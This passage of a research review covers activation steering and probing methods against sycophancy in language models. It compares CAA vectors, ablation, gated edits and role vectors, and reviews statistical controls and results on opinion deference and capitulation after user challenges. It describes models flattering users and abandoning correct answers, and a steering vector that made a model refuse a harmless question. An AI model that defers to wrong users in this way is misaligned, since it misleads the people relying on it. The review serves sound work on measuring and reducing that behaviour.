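Sadeghi and Becker found that, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best classifier was not the best direction for steering. The best classifiers ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the mean difference. But on truthfulness, the best classifier had just 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. On sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better, though that advantage shrank or vanished when the texts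 used for probing matched those used for steering. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test sycophancy, but Genadi and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting it and steering it. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream detected capitulation with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its weights was less effective at keeping answers correct after a challenge than steering a few attention heads.

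Probes can also pick up any feature that correlates with the label, such as reply length. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) controls for length by dropping the longest and shortest examples from each group until the average lengths match.

Moving a probe's output is therefore a poor test of an edit. *RAPTOR* (2026) set the strength for each activation so that the probe's probability reached about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and almost always hit that target, but the generated text still had to be evaluated separately. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct more often, including probe weights and mean differences. In small tests, the outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently improved answers to new questions. A sensible response is to use one direction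 for detection and another for steering, as some edits against memorised text do.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

With 32 layers and nine strengths, a single direction gives 288 possible edits, and some will score well by chance. If a researcher picks the best edit on the test questions and reports its score on those same questions, that score will be too high on average. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer this way, by its effect on the 50 questions they had not used to compute the vector. Neighbouring layers gave similar effects, so the choice may not have inflated their results much.

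*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a cleaner design to test CAA on seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 questions to build the vector, 300 to choose settings and 300 for the final test. He first scanned every layer at strengths of −1 and 1. He then tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2, at each of the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest total effect in the two directions. After choosing the layer, he chose the strength that had the largest effect on the behaviour while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit, and then froze all the settings.

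The edits had nearly the same average effect on new questions. Across 109 different edits, the average change in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the edits and 0.124 on the final test. Edits were less reliable at staying within the accuracy limits. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 edits both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj required even the low end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, so some of the failures may reflect small samples rather than real damage.

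The best layer varied by model. In Llama 2 7B it was between 11 and 13 of 32, and in Qwen2.5 7B between 17 and 19 of 28. One argument for probes is that their accuracy might identify a good layer to edit before anyone tries steering, whereas with the mean difference a researcher has to try each layer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tests this on speech models, with mixed results. In one setting for the speech recogniser Whisper, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the benefit of steering. The best layer was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. In another model, HuBERT, the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. Probe accuracy can narrow the search, but researchers still have to test the edit itself.

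Methods also differ in which tokens they edit. CAA adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the edit once, at the last token of the prompt. For the sycophancy vectors in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, editing the newest token at each step of generation worked better than editing the whole prompt or the whole sequence.

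A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the activations. In the example, $0.5v$ has length 1.12 and $h$ has length 4.12, so subtracting $0.5v$ moves $h$ by about 27% of its length. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B, mainly because Qwen's activations are smaller. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

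Applying an edit too strongly breaks the model. At a strength of 500, one of Kelkar and colleagues' vectors made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over. On a multiple-choice test, a broken model may choose between A and B more or less at random, which looks like an improvement if the model was very sycophantic before. Some researchers therefore limit broken answers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* allows at most 10% of answers to be neither sycophantic nor non-sycophantic.

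### Applying the edit

Steering with strength $\alpha$ is a single addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = -0.5$, the activation $(4,1)$ becomes $(4,1) - (1,-0.5) = (3, 1.5)$. Every activation moves by the same amount, whether or not it started on the sycophantic side.

Ablation uses the same projection that removed gender from word vectors, with $v$ in place of the classifier's weights:

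$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

For $h = (4,1)$ and $v = (2,-1)$, the dot product $h \cdot v$ is $4 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 7$, and $\|v\|^2$ is 5. Ablation therefore subtracts $\frac{7}{5}v = 1.4v$ from $h$, which gives $(1.2, 2.4)$, a vector with no component along $v$. In effect, ablation is steering with a strength that depends on the activation.

The honest average $(1,2)$ has no component along $v$, so ablation leaves it unchanged. In real models, the honest average usually does have one. If honest activations normally have a large component along $v$, setting it to zero produces activations that rarely occurred during training. This may be why plain ablation failed on the Gemma-3 models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment.

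A gate applies the edit only to activations that seem to need it. With $\hat{v} = v/\|v\|$, the unit vector along $v$, and a threshold $\theta$, gated steering is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } h\cdot\hat{v} > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\theta = 2$. The projection of $(4,1)$ onto $\hat{v}$ is $7/\sqrt{5} \approx 3.13$, so the gate fires. For the activation $(2,1)$, the projection is $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$, so the edit is not applied.

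| Activation | Projection onto $\hat{v}$ | Steering, $\alpha = -0.5$ | Ablation | Gated steering, $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3.13 | (3, 1.5) | (1.2, 2.4) | (3, 1.5) |
| (2, 1) | 1.34 | (1, 1.5) | (0.8, 1.6) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 2), the honest average | 0 | (0, 2.5) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

Plain steering pushes the honest average further away from the sycophantic one, to $(0, 2.5)$. That could make a model disagree with users who are right.

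The direction for the gate need not be the one for the edit. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used a condition vector $c$ to decide when to add a separate behaviour vector $v$. Their gate fires when

$$\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|} > \theta$$

The left-hand side is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $c$, so the length of the activation doesn't matter. They also apply a smoothing function to the projection, and at some layers the gate fires below the threshold instead of above it. To find a condition vector for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts and matched each with a harmless instruction. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which the centred averages varied most. Finally, they used a grid search to choose the layer,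 the threshold and whether the gate fires above or below it. Once the gate has fired, the software adds $v$ at every later step.

In one example, a refusal vector made a small Qwen model decline to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered, but it wrongly named the European Union as the first country.

Gating helps only if the gate is accurate. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions, and compared gated and ungated edits at strengths that lost the same number of correct answers. Of the wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently when asked again, the gated edit turned 29% into "I don't know" in Llama 3.1 8B, against 25% without the gate. It turned 25% against 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, and 17% against 15% in Gemma-3 12B. The probe's gate failed their test in Llama and passed it in Qwen. A simpler gate, based on how uncertain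 the model was about the first token of its answer, passed in Llama and failed in Qwen.

### The checks a sound study needs

If sycophancy falls after an edit, the direction may really have something to do with sycophancy, but there are duller explanations. Each of these checks deals with one of them:

| Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Test questions that played no part in finding the direction or choosing settings | The edit only suits the examples behind those choices |
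| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance that large would have the same effect |
| Directions computed from shuffled labels | The method produces such directions from any set of examples |
| Each question with its answers in both orders | The edit makes the model favour a letter |
| A direction that should certainly work | The test is too strict to detect a real effect |

Held-out questions matter more than usual because activations have many dimensions. A linear classifier can almost always separate 500 examples perfectly in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even if the labels are random. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) argues that studies with contrast sets of typical size need an explicit control for this overfitting.

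Researchers need several random directions, because one may be unrepresentative. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. Kelkar and colleagues drew ten random vectors for each model. These hardly affected sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, at the strength of the CAA edit, they lowered the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by an average of 1.10 (standard deviation 0.83). CAA's effect exceeded that average by less than two standard deviations. Some of the apparent success of steering on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

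Directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive to some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore rescales every direction until it causes the same KL divergence on unrelated text. Raj used a similar control as well as random directions of equal length, and both had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for CAA.

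Shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect, whereas a random direction that matches the usual spread of activations tests whether any typical direction would do, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains. For contrast pairs, shuffling means reversing a random selection of the differences before averaging. The resulting direction can still be close to the original, which makes the test less thorough. Suppose $v = (2,-1)$ came from two pairs with differences $(3,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Reversing the second and averaging gives $(1, 0)$, which after rescaling is nearly the same as $v$, with a cosine of 0.89.

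Luo and colleagues measured how often shuffling the labels produces a direction close to the real one, using a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. A quarter of 320 shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. None of 320 random directions matched the real direction's average effect, but four of the shuffled ones exceeded it, and all four had cosines above 0.8. The real direction therefore failed the shuffled-label test at the strict threshold they had set in advance, partly because some of the controls were close copies of it. They recommend publishing the cosines with the result. An average over shuffled directions can hide the problem because about half of them point away from the real direction and cancel out the rest.

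The effect of answer order is easy to check. Kelkar and colleagues showed every question in both orders because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), three random directions changed the log-odds of a sycophantic answer in SmolLM3-3B by at most 0.22, but changed the log-odds of A against B by up to 0.50. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering had large effects with the original answer labels and with two other answer formats, but the effects averaged about zero when the researchers reversed the labels.

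Finally, a direction can fail because the test is impossible to pass, so a study needs a positive control. Luo and colleagues used a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, which is easy to verify. It passed their full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The sycophancy direction in Qwen had failed a similar set. Besides the shuffled-label result, it failed a requirement to outperform the control directions even on the questions where it worked worst. The edit had moved the model the wrong way on at least seven of 128 questions.

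## How much do edits reduce sycophancy?

Edits often reduce sycophancy, but by widely varying amounts. In the best published case, an edit removed 90% of the influence a user's opinion had on a model's choice of answer. In a much weaker case, a model gave in to the user about four fewer times in a test of some 160 questions. Random vectors sometimes produce a fair part of the same effect, and a study of two very small models found no direction that looked worth steering along.

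Some of this variation comes from the unit of measurement. Some researchers count sycophantic answers, while others measure the log-odds of one:

$$s = \log p(\text{sycophantic answer}) - \log p(\text{other answer})$$

An edit can greatly reduce the log-odds $s$ of the sycophantic answer while changing few or none of the model's answers. If $s$ falls from 3 to 1, the sycophantic answer goes from about 20 times as likely as the other one to less than 3 times as likely, but a model that always gives its most likely answer will still give the sycophantic one.

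### Agreement with a stated opinion

The first systematic results came from the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting their contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector made the models less likely to choose the answer that matched the user's views, and that adding it made them more likely to. But Llama 2 is long obsolete, and the test was mostly a choice between two lettered answers.

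CAA has done less well on later models in the hands of researchers using it as a baseline. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* reports results for three models from 2024. In one test, the user gives an opinion on a claim about a language task, such as whether two sentences are duplicates, and the claim has an objectively correct answer. Here are the results with no edit and with the CAA vector strongly subtracted:

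| Model | Sycophantic answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.0% → 51.0% | 39.0% → 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4% → 76.8% | 25.6% → 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% → 67.9% | 13.6% → 24.7% |

Only Llama gave both fewer sycophantic answers and more honest ones after the edit. On Gemma, both kinds of answer became rarer because a fifth of the replies were now neither sycophantic nor honest. A weaker edit did better on Gemma, with 52.4% sycophantic and 47.6% honest answers. These results are for a rival method, which its inventors might have tuned more carefully.

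Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with or without a line such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average, though they would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed agreement by no more than 4.4% within any one model.

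They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, runs with and without the user's opinion looked alike until about layer 16 of 32. After that, the model came to favour the correct answer if the opinion was absent. With the opinion present, it never strongly preferred the correct answer, and the user's answer was ahead from about layer 19.

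Wang and colleagues swapped activations between runs where the user stated an opinion and runs where the user didn't. Putting the activation from the opinion-free run into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, though the paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47% in the opinion-free runs.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the swap was made at layer 32, Llama's last. Only the conversion to token scores follows that layer, so swapping its activation comes close to swapping the finished answer. The result confirms that the activations differ in a way that affects the answer, but it doesn't show at which layer the opinion has its effect. The swap also isn't a practical remedy, because it requires running the question without the opinion, and anyone who can do that could use the answer from that run.

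### Vectors built for another purpose

Kelkar and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a vector is built from examples of sycophancy. They compared role vectors from a public library, computed without sycophancy data, with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 labelled pairs. Each role vector is the average activation while the model plays a role, such as a sceptic or a judge, minus the average while it responds as its usual self.

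The test consisted of 300 questions in which the user states a view on philosophy and the model chooses between two answers. Most such questions have no agreed right answer, so this measures deference to opinions and not factual error. Without an edit, Gemma 2 27B chose the user's side 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84% of the time. The table gives the change in average log-odds and, in brackets, the change in the share of sycophantic answers in percentage points:

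| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Ten random vectors, at the roles' strength | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |
| Ten random vectors, at CAA's strength | −0.22 (−0.5) | −1.10 (−5.3) |

In the paper's headline figures, the three roles on average reduced log-odds 68% as much as CAA on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. However, they reduced sycophantic answers slightly more than CAA on Gemma and only 62% as much on Qwen, largely because the Judge vector changed Qwen's log-odds a lot but its answers very little.

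Part of the effect on Qwen may just come from disturbing the model. The roles' effects on log-odds were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors on Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma. The answer rates are more encouraging, since random vectors barely changed them while CAA, Skeptic and Devil's Advocate changed them by 17 to 21 points.

Another result on Qwen supports the same conclusion as the random vectors. Steering it *away* from a Contrarian role cut its log-odds by 2.27, exactly as much as steering it *towards* Devil's Advocate. On Gemma, steering towards the Contrarian role reduced sycophancy. A Scientist role also needed opposite signs in the two models. Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of their averages and reported them in an appendix. Their results don't fit the explanation that a model becomes less sycophantic when it acts more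 critically. The results for agreeable roles don't fit it either, since steering Gemma towards a Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator role had next to no effect.

The role vectors are nearly orthogonal to the CAA vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. Quite different directions can evidently reduce sycophancy, so a vector's success is poor evidence that it is *the* sycophancy direction. The evidence also doesn't show that role vectors are safer than CAA. In the abstract on the ICML conference site, Kelkar and colleagues said that role vectors, unlike CAA, preserve accuracy when the user is right. They dropped this from the current version because a new round of grading credited CAA with the correct answer on all 16 factual claims tested.

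### Edits that adjust to each activation

Unlike CAA, two methods from August 2026 make the size of the edit depend on the activation.

PCA-guided scaling starts from 200 pairs of prompts. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to pick out a subspace of 100 or 150 dimensions in which the differences within pairs vary most. At one layer it then splits each activation $h$ into a fixed offset $\mu$, a part $u$ inside the subspace and a remainder $r$, and scales the last two:

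$$h' = \mu + \beta^2 u + \beta r$$

At $\beta = 1$ nothing changes. At $\beta = 1.5$ the part inside the subspace becomes 2.25 times as long and the remainder 1.5 times as long, so the subspace part makes up a larger share of the activation. This makes the models more honest, and $\beta$ below 1 makes them more sycophantic. That is strange, because raising $\beta$ enlarges whatever component is already there, sycophantic or not. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* therefore reports the effect as an observation and makes no claim about the mechanism.

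Across three models and three datasets, the method cut sycophantic answers by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.2 for CAA and 13.4 for examples in the prompt. These averages use the largest change at any strength in each test, which inflates all of them by chance, so a gap of two points means little. The method's clearer advantage is that its effect is predictable. The rank correlation between $\beta$ and honesty averaged +0.92, where +1 would mean that every increase in $\beta$ raised honesty. For CAA the correlation was −0.12, so increasing the strength was about as likely to lower honesty as to raise it.

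Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, worked on mixture-of-experts models. In these, a layer has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers define sycophancy as the change that a stated opinion causes, which they call belief push:

$$\Delta = s(\text{prompt with the opinion}) - s(\text{prompt without it})$$

This definition works well for questions of opinion. If a model would have picked the user's answer anyway, $\Delta$ is zero and the agreement doesn't count as sycophantic. The target is zero, so an edit that makes the model contradict the user scores no better than one that brings $\Delta$ to zero.

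They found their direction similarly, from the difference between activations with and without the opinion while holding the answer fixed. They used 8,234 matched items made from Anthropic's sycophancy questions. They then located the parts of the model that carry the opinion's influence by swapping one component's activations at a time between matched runs. This is more informative than a swap at the last layer, because the rest of the model still has to compute the answer. The components they selected were all in the upper half of each model's layers and included only 8 to 13 attention heads per model.

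At those components they compared three edits. One subtracts a fixed vector. Another, conditional subtraction, is ablation with an adjustable strength, so an output with only a small component along the direction hardly changes. The third edit is a learned gate, a small trained function that reads the activation and multiplies the subtraction by a number between 0 and 1, instead of switching it on at a threshold. This is how much of the belief push each edit removed:

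| Edit | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction | 42% | 31% | 38% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% | 87% | 60% |
| Learned gate | 90% | 63% | 32% |

Conditional subtraction clearly beat fixed subtraction in all three models. Only one model showed the 90% reduction, and on Granite the learned gate did worse than the fixed edit. The percentages refer to log-odds, so a 90% reduction doesn't mean that sycophantic answers became 90% rarer.

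On school maths problems, conditional subtraction kept 92–103% of the unedited score and fixed subtraction only 65–75%, which fits the idea that an edit should leave unrelated activations alone. On MMLU, fixed subtraction did better, keeping 92–99% against 80–86% for conditional subtraction. The chosen conditional edits may have been stronger, or ordinary knowledge questions may also have a component along the "belief" direction, which would make the conditional edit less selective than it looks. Hassani and colleagues edited activations only at the token where the model chooses an option, so their results don't extend to free conversation.

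### Capitulation after a challenge

Genadi and colleagues tested edits against capitulation on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with questions from TruthfulQA. The model answered freely, the user expressed doubt, and GPT-4o graded the answers before and after. The capitulation rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong:

| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
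| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLP block, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Editing attention heads worked best in both models. Editing the residual stream worked poorly, although the probe there had detected capitulation in Gemma with 99.6% accuracy. On Llama, it did slightly worse than steering the heads in a random direction. Steering four MLP blocks at once reduced the accuracy of Llama's first answers from 51.8% to 41.5% and made some outputs repetitive, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

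The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions almost exactly, which is a fifth of TruthfulQA. On that reading, the head edits changed these numbers of answers:

| Answers | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 86 → 90 | 85 → 84 |
| Right at first, wrong after the challenge | 35 → 31 | 44 → 21 |
| Wrong at first, right after the challenge | 19 → 29 | 20 → 18 |

After the edit, Gemma capitulated only four fewer times, which could easily be chance. Its accuracy after the challenge still rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, mostly because it corrected ten more wrong answers. The edit apparently helped Gemma reconsider more than stand firm. Llama kept many more of its right answers and made about as many useful corrections as before, which is what one would hope for from an edit against capitulation.

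Editing along the probe direction cut Llama's capitulation rate from 51.7% to 25.0%. Random vectors applied in similar places cut it only to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement may have nothing to do with the probe direction.

Genadi and colleagues also applied the head edits to two other sets of questions, where the effects were smaller. On MMLU, capitulation fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On ARC, a set of science questions, it fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama. Random edits changed these rates by about two points at most. Some of the effect therefore carries over to new material, but the edits no longer halve capitulation in Llama.

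Attention patterns may explain why the heads are a good place to edit. The 32 heads in Gemma with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. Editing the first group could therefore weaken the objection's influence on the new answer before it reaches the residual stream. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is only correlational.

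Capitulation also seems to be distinct from ignorance. Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction, found with the method from *Inference-Time Intervention*, made answers more accurate both before and after the challenge but barely changed the capitulation rate. The truthfulness and capitulation directions were also very different, with an average cosine of −0.22.

The strongest negative evidence also concerns capitulation, and comes from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, September 2026). They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers with one of four scripted replies. Qwen replaced a right answer with a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%, which gave the study many cases of capitulation to examine.

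They took the activation at the last token before the model's second answer and looked for a direction that separated cases where the model would capitulate from cases where it would hold firm. They scored each direction by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen firm answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means perfect separation.

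In a pilot with Qwen, the direction given by the difference between averages scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. Overfitting was very likely because the pilot had only 52 challenges, from 13 questions, and each activation had 1,536 numbers. With 355 challenges, the Qwen score was 0.62 on the examples used to find the direction and 0.58 on held-out questions. For Llama, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.55.

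They also repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels to set a threshold. Qwen's score of 0.58 was just above it, and Llama's 0.55 was below it. Both were far below the 0.70 they had required in advance. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to separate prompts with a challenge from prompts without one, and it scored 1.00 in both models.

The study also found that searching replies for the correct answer's name underestimated capitulation by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama, compared with using a language model as judge. The search misses replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which capitulate but contain the correct answer, "Mars". With this method, an edit that only changed the wording of replies could appear to reduce sycophancy.

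The wording of the challenge also mattered, and its effect differed between models. Qwen gave up 49.7% of its right answers after plain doubt and 37.7% after an emotional appeal, while Llama gave up 37.8% and 52.4%. A claim of expertise was no more effective than plain doubt in either model, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding for opinions. An edit tested against one kind of challenge in one model may therefore do much less against another.

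### Apologies and hedged agreement

A model can stop giving in to users and still be obsequious. In an example from Genadi and colleagues, Gemma with edited attention heads tells the user that they are "absolutely correct to question me", apologises, and then repeats its correct answer about Tyrannosaurus rex. The grader rightly counts this as accurate, though the user may well take it as a concession.

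*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure such differences with a benchmark of 420 prompts. Each prompt comes with a well-reasoned reply and a sycophantic one, and the model has to choose the better one. In one prompt, an exhausted employee asks if their manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment. The sycophantic reply finds some truth in the manager's view and suggests a middle ground, which *Beacon* calls hedged sycophancy. In another type, emotional framing, the reply reassures the user instead of reasoning.

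Adding a mean-difference vector computed from 45 prompts to Qwen2.5 7B's activations raised its accuracy in judging 45 other prompts from 66.67% to a reported 75.76%. The second figure can't be quite right for 45 items, since 34 correct answers would be 75.56%. Emotional framing's share of the errors fell from 46.67% to 18.18%, while hedged sycophancy's share rose from 26.67% to 63.64%.

The percentages fit 15 errors before the edit and 11 after. On those counts, emotional-framing errors fell from seven to two, while hedged errors rose from four to seven. Hedged agreement therefore persisted after the edit and may have become more common, though a change of three errors is weak evidence. *Beacon* also has the tested model label its own errors, so steering could have changed the labels as well as the choices. The result is still consistent with a vector that averages many examples. If most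 of those examples involve open emotional agreement, subtler forms will have less influence on the vector.

Some evidence also comes from longer replies. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* reports a test with stories told by people who had behaved badly but thought they were in the right. A sycophantic model accepts their account. With the scaling edit, the share of honest replies from Qwen2.5 7B rose from 57.9% to 87.0%. Each setting had 30 stories, but the researchers left out replies that their judge couldn't classify, and the percentages are consistent with 11 of 19 replies and 20 of 23. The result is promising for a subspace learned from multiple-choice questions, but 30 stories are too few to show how well the edit would work in everyday conversation.

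### Why the findings differ

Size is the most obvious difference between the studies. The models without a usable capitulation direction had 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, while most of the successful edits involved models of 3 to 32 billion. A clear direction may appear only in larger models. In Llama 3.2, head edits halved capitulation in the 3-billion-parameter version, while the 1-billion version had no usable direction. But the two studies examined different parts of the model and used different questions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Running both protocols on both versions would isolate it.

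Where the edit is made probably matters more. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* reports a negative result for the residual stream, where Genadi and colleagues also had little success, and names attention heads as a place still to search. However, edits to the residual stream have reduced sycophancy on questions of opinion in several models.

The gap between a probe accuracy of 99.6% and an AUROC of 0.58 may be due to where in the text the activations were read. Genadi and colleagues appear to have trained their probes on conversations that already included the model's second answer. Such a probe can detect that the model has already given way, and "My apologies" is a strong clue. Aamir and Bin Adil read the activation before the model began that answer, so their direction had to predict whether it would give way. This is much harder, especially if the outcome depends on how well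 the model has learned the particular fact.

The studies also differ in what their directions were meant to separate. Aamir and Bin Adil compared capitulations with firm answers, all given after a challenge, while Hassani and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion. Both results could be right if every challenge adds the same push towards giving way and the model's confidence in its answer determines whether the push succeeds. The push would then be equally strong in capitulations and firm answers, so a direction could not separate them, but subtracting the push would still prevent capitulations.

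In that case, a low AUROC would be a poor reason to give up on steering. An AUROC threshold of 0.70 would also have excluded some of Sadeghi and Becker's mean-difference directions, which often steered better than the best classifiers. Aamir and Bin Adil decided in advance not to test steering if the direction failed, which was a sensible guard against picking favourable results but left it unknown whether steering would have worked in those two models.

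The remaining difference is the form of sycophancy. A model can defer to someone's view on philosophy without losing accuracy, whereas capitulation means abandoning an answer it has just given. Results for one may not carry over to the other, and neither test measures hedging or flattery. In the two small models, a direction perfectly separates prompts with a challenge from prompts without one. An easy next experiment would be to subtract that direction and see whether the models capitulate less or just stop responding to objections, including good ones.

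## Do the edits remove deference to the user or agreement in general?

A model that contradicted everybody would do very well on most tests of sycophancy. The user in these tests is usually wrong, or holds an opinion that can't be right or wrong, so the model gets credit whenever it disagrees. Suppose an edit lowers agreement with false claims from 60% to 20%. The model may have become less deferential, or just more inclined to answer "no". To find out which, a researcher has to include users who are right. If agreement with true claims stays at 95%, the edit has reduced deference, but if it drops to 55%, the edit has mostly made the model contrary.

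The usual way of finding a direction makes it quite likely that the edits remove agreement in general. In CAA's contrast pairs, only the sycophantic answer sides with the user, so the difference between the average activations reflects agreement as well as anything specific to deference. Panickssery saw a hint of this in 2023, when subtracting her vector made Llama 2 more disagreeable in general. Kelkar and colleagues tested for this problem using 16 factual claims and found no errors from CAA, but only eight of the claims were true, which is too few to detect a moderate loss of agreement with true claims.

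### Asking about both sides of a question

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, set out three hypotheses about what a sycophancy direction does. All three predict less agreement on the usual tests, so they differ only in what happens when the user is right:

| Hypothesis | Sycophantic agreement | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is specific to sycophancy | Falls | Unchanged |
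| The direction pushes uniformly towards "no" | Falls | Falls equally |
| The direction pushes towards "no", but some agreement is easier to shift | Falls | Falls by a different amount |

In dual-stance evaluation, the user takes one side of a topic in one conversation and the opposite side in a separate one. Buchan wrote 25 topics with two stances each, for a total of 50 items. Six topics were pure matters of taste, such as cats against dogs, and seven were matters of opinion on which training might have given the model a preference, such as remote work. Six were common misconceptions, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory, and six were settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

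Buchan used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. He prompted it to act as a friend in casual conversation and give its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis", beginning with yes or no. He asked about each item 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling. He computed the direction at layer 8 of 32 by subtracting the average activation before agreeing answers from the average before disagreeing ones. He then added this vector, multiplied by two, while the model answered.

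Even the unedited model has to be tested on both sides of a topic to distinguish sycophancy from a preference. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time that films are better than books, so it had a fairly stable preference for books. The 90% figure alone would have looked like sycophancy. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with 100% of the users who preferred cats and 95% of those who preferred dogs. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and seven topics met that standard.

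The edit cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 88.9%, from a baseline of 93.2%. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14.3%, from a baseline of 95.7%. The edited model was less likely to affirm that the Earth is round, that the moon landing was real and that vaccines don't cause autism. The second drop rules out the first hypothesis for this direction.

The baseline for true statements seems to leave out one of the six facts. The published rates average 95.7% only if the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time is excluded. The model accepted that statement just 55% of the time. With it included, both baselines are close to 90%, and Buchan gives the drop across all six facts as 20%. The contrast with the sycophantic topics is large either way.

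The edit only did harm on settled facts. The unedited model accepted the false versions of the six facts less than 6% of the time, so there was almost no agreement to remove, and the edit didn't change those answers. A test with only false statements would therefore not have shown the damage.

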